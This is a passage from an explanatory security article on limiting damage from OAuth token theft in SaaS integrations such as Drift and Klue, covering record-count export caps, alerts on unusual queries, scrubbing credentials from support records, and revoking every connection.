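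Tying tokens to their holder does not help when the attacker is the approved holder. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to Salesforce. The attackers controlled that app, so tokens tied to it would still have worked for them.

### Limits on exports and alerts on unusual queries

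A limit on the number of requests would hardly have slowed the theft from Cloudflare, because one bulk job can export an entire table. The limit has to count records. Suppose a company has 500,000 support cases, and its chat agent normally reads 200 a day. With a cap of 2,000 a day, the agent still has plenty of room, while a thief who goes unnoticed for 11 days can take at most

2,000 × 11 ÷ 500,000 = 4.4% of the cases.

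A thief who knows what to look for can do more damage within that cap. Clari/Salesloft published a sample query showing that the attackers searched support cases for patterns typical of secrets. AWS key identifiers, for example, often begin with AKIA. If only 300 cases contain credentials, a thief could find and read them all in a day without reaching the cap. An agent that reads one case at a time should therefore not be able to search the text of every case. A backup program that needs to export everything can use a separate account.

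Alerts could have helped at Cloudflare because the attackers explored for so long. They logged in from an unfamiliar address four and a half days before the export, so an alert then would have left plenty of time to respond. An alert at the start of the export would have left just over three minutes. It is therefore safer to block bulk exports automatically until a person approves them.

Microsoft found that activity in these campaigns often looked the same as normal traffic from a connected app. Its security product now raises an alert when an app uses an address or type of record it has not used before. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, advises them to look for unexpected program names such as `python-requests`, which the Drift attackers' scripts used. This is a weaker sign because an attacker can easily change the name. Lists of suspicious addresses can also be wrong. Microsoft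 removed two addresses from its own list after discovering that they belonged to a researcher.

Agents make unusual queries harder to detect. The attackers listed record types, examined fields and counted rows before they took anything, much as the agents in the Berkeley studies explored a database before answering a question. An agent that answers open-ended questions may routinely query tables it hasn't used before. The network address and the amount of data leaving the database are probably better signs of an attack.

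### Keeping secrets out of records

The simplest way to protect credentials in a support database is not to store them there. Cloudflare built tools to find its tokens in the stolen text by searching for known patterns and for strings too random to be ordinary words. A company could run the same kind of check before it saves a message, blank out any likely credential and ask the customer to cancel it.

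The check would miss a simple password such as "bluekettle7". It might also remove a harmless order number, but the support worker can ask for that again. Old records need to be searched too, because a key that someone pasted three years ago may still work.

### Revoking every connection

Klue, a company that collects information about its customers' competitors, responded much faster than Salesloft to a similar theft in 2026. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) explains that on June 11 an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to insert code into Klue's integration service and collect customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected software and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. In the Drift case, the tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known theft from Salesforce.

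Even Klue's response came too late to prevent data theft. According to Datadog Security Labs, which cites the security company Huntress, the attacker got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never revoked. Revoking it in time might have prevented the incident. Microsoft's product now lists apps that have been inactive for 90 days or more so that companies can remove their access.

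One supplier can hold tokens for many services. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on the Klue breach lists nine services, including Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and Zoom. The company that revokes access needs to know about all of them. Salesloft could invalidate its customers' OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to cancel each key themselves in that service.

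Okta supports a proposed standard, IPSIE, that would let services send each other alerts about a compromise and revoke tokens across all connected applications. This could have shortened the three days between the revocation of Drift's tokens and the warning to Cloudflare. IPSIE would not automatically cancel an AWS key found in a support case, because no service records the connection between that key and the stolen Drift token.

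Companies therefore need their own list of connections, showing who can cancel each one and how. If a company has 30 connections and each takes 20 minutes to revoke and replace, one person needs ten hours. A rehearsal can show which steps fail, which connections nobody knew about, and what stops working when a connection is cut. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product, Salesloft's customers lost access to their sales forecasts, and many had to reconcile their data before they could reconnect.

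Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not just Drift, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. It now replaces those credentials every week, which also gives its staff practice for the next emergency.
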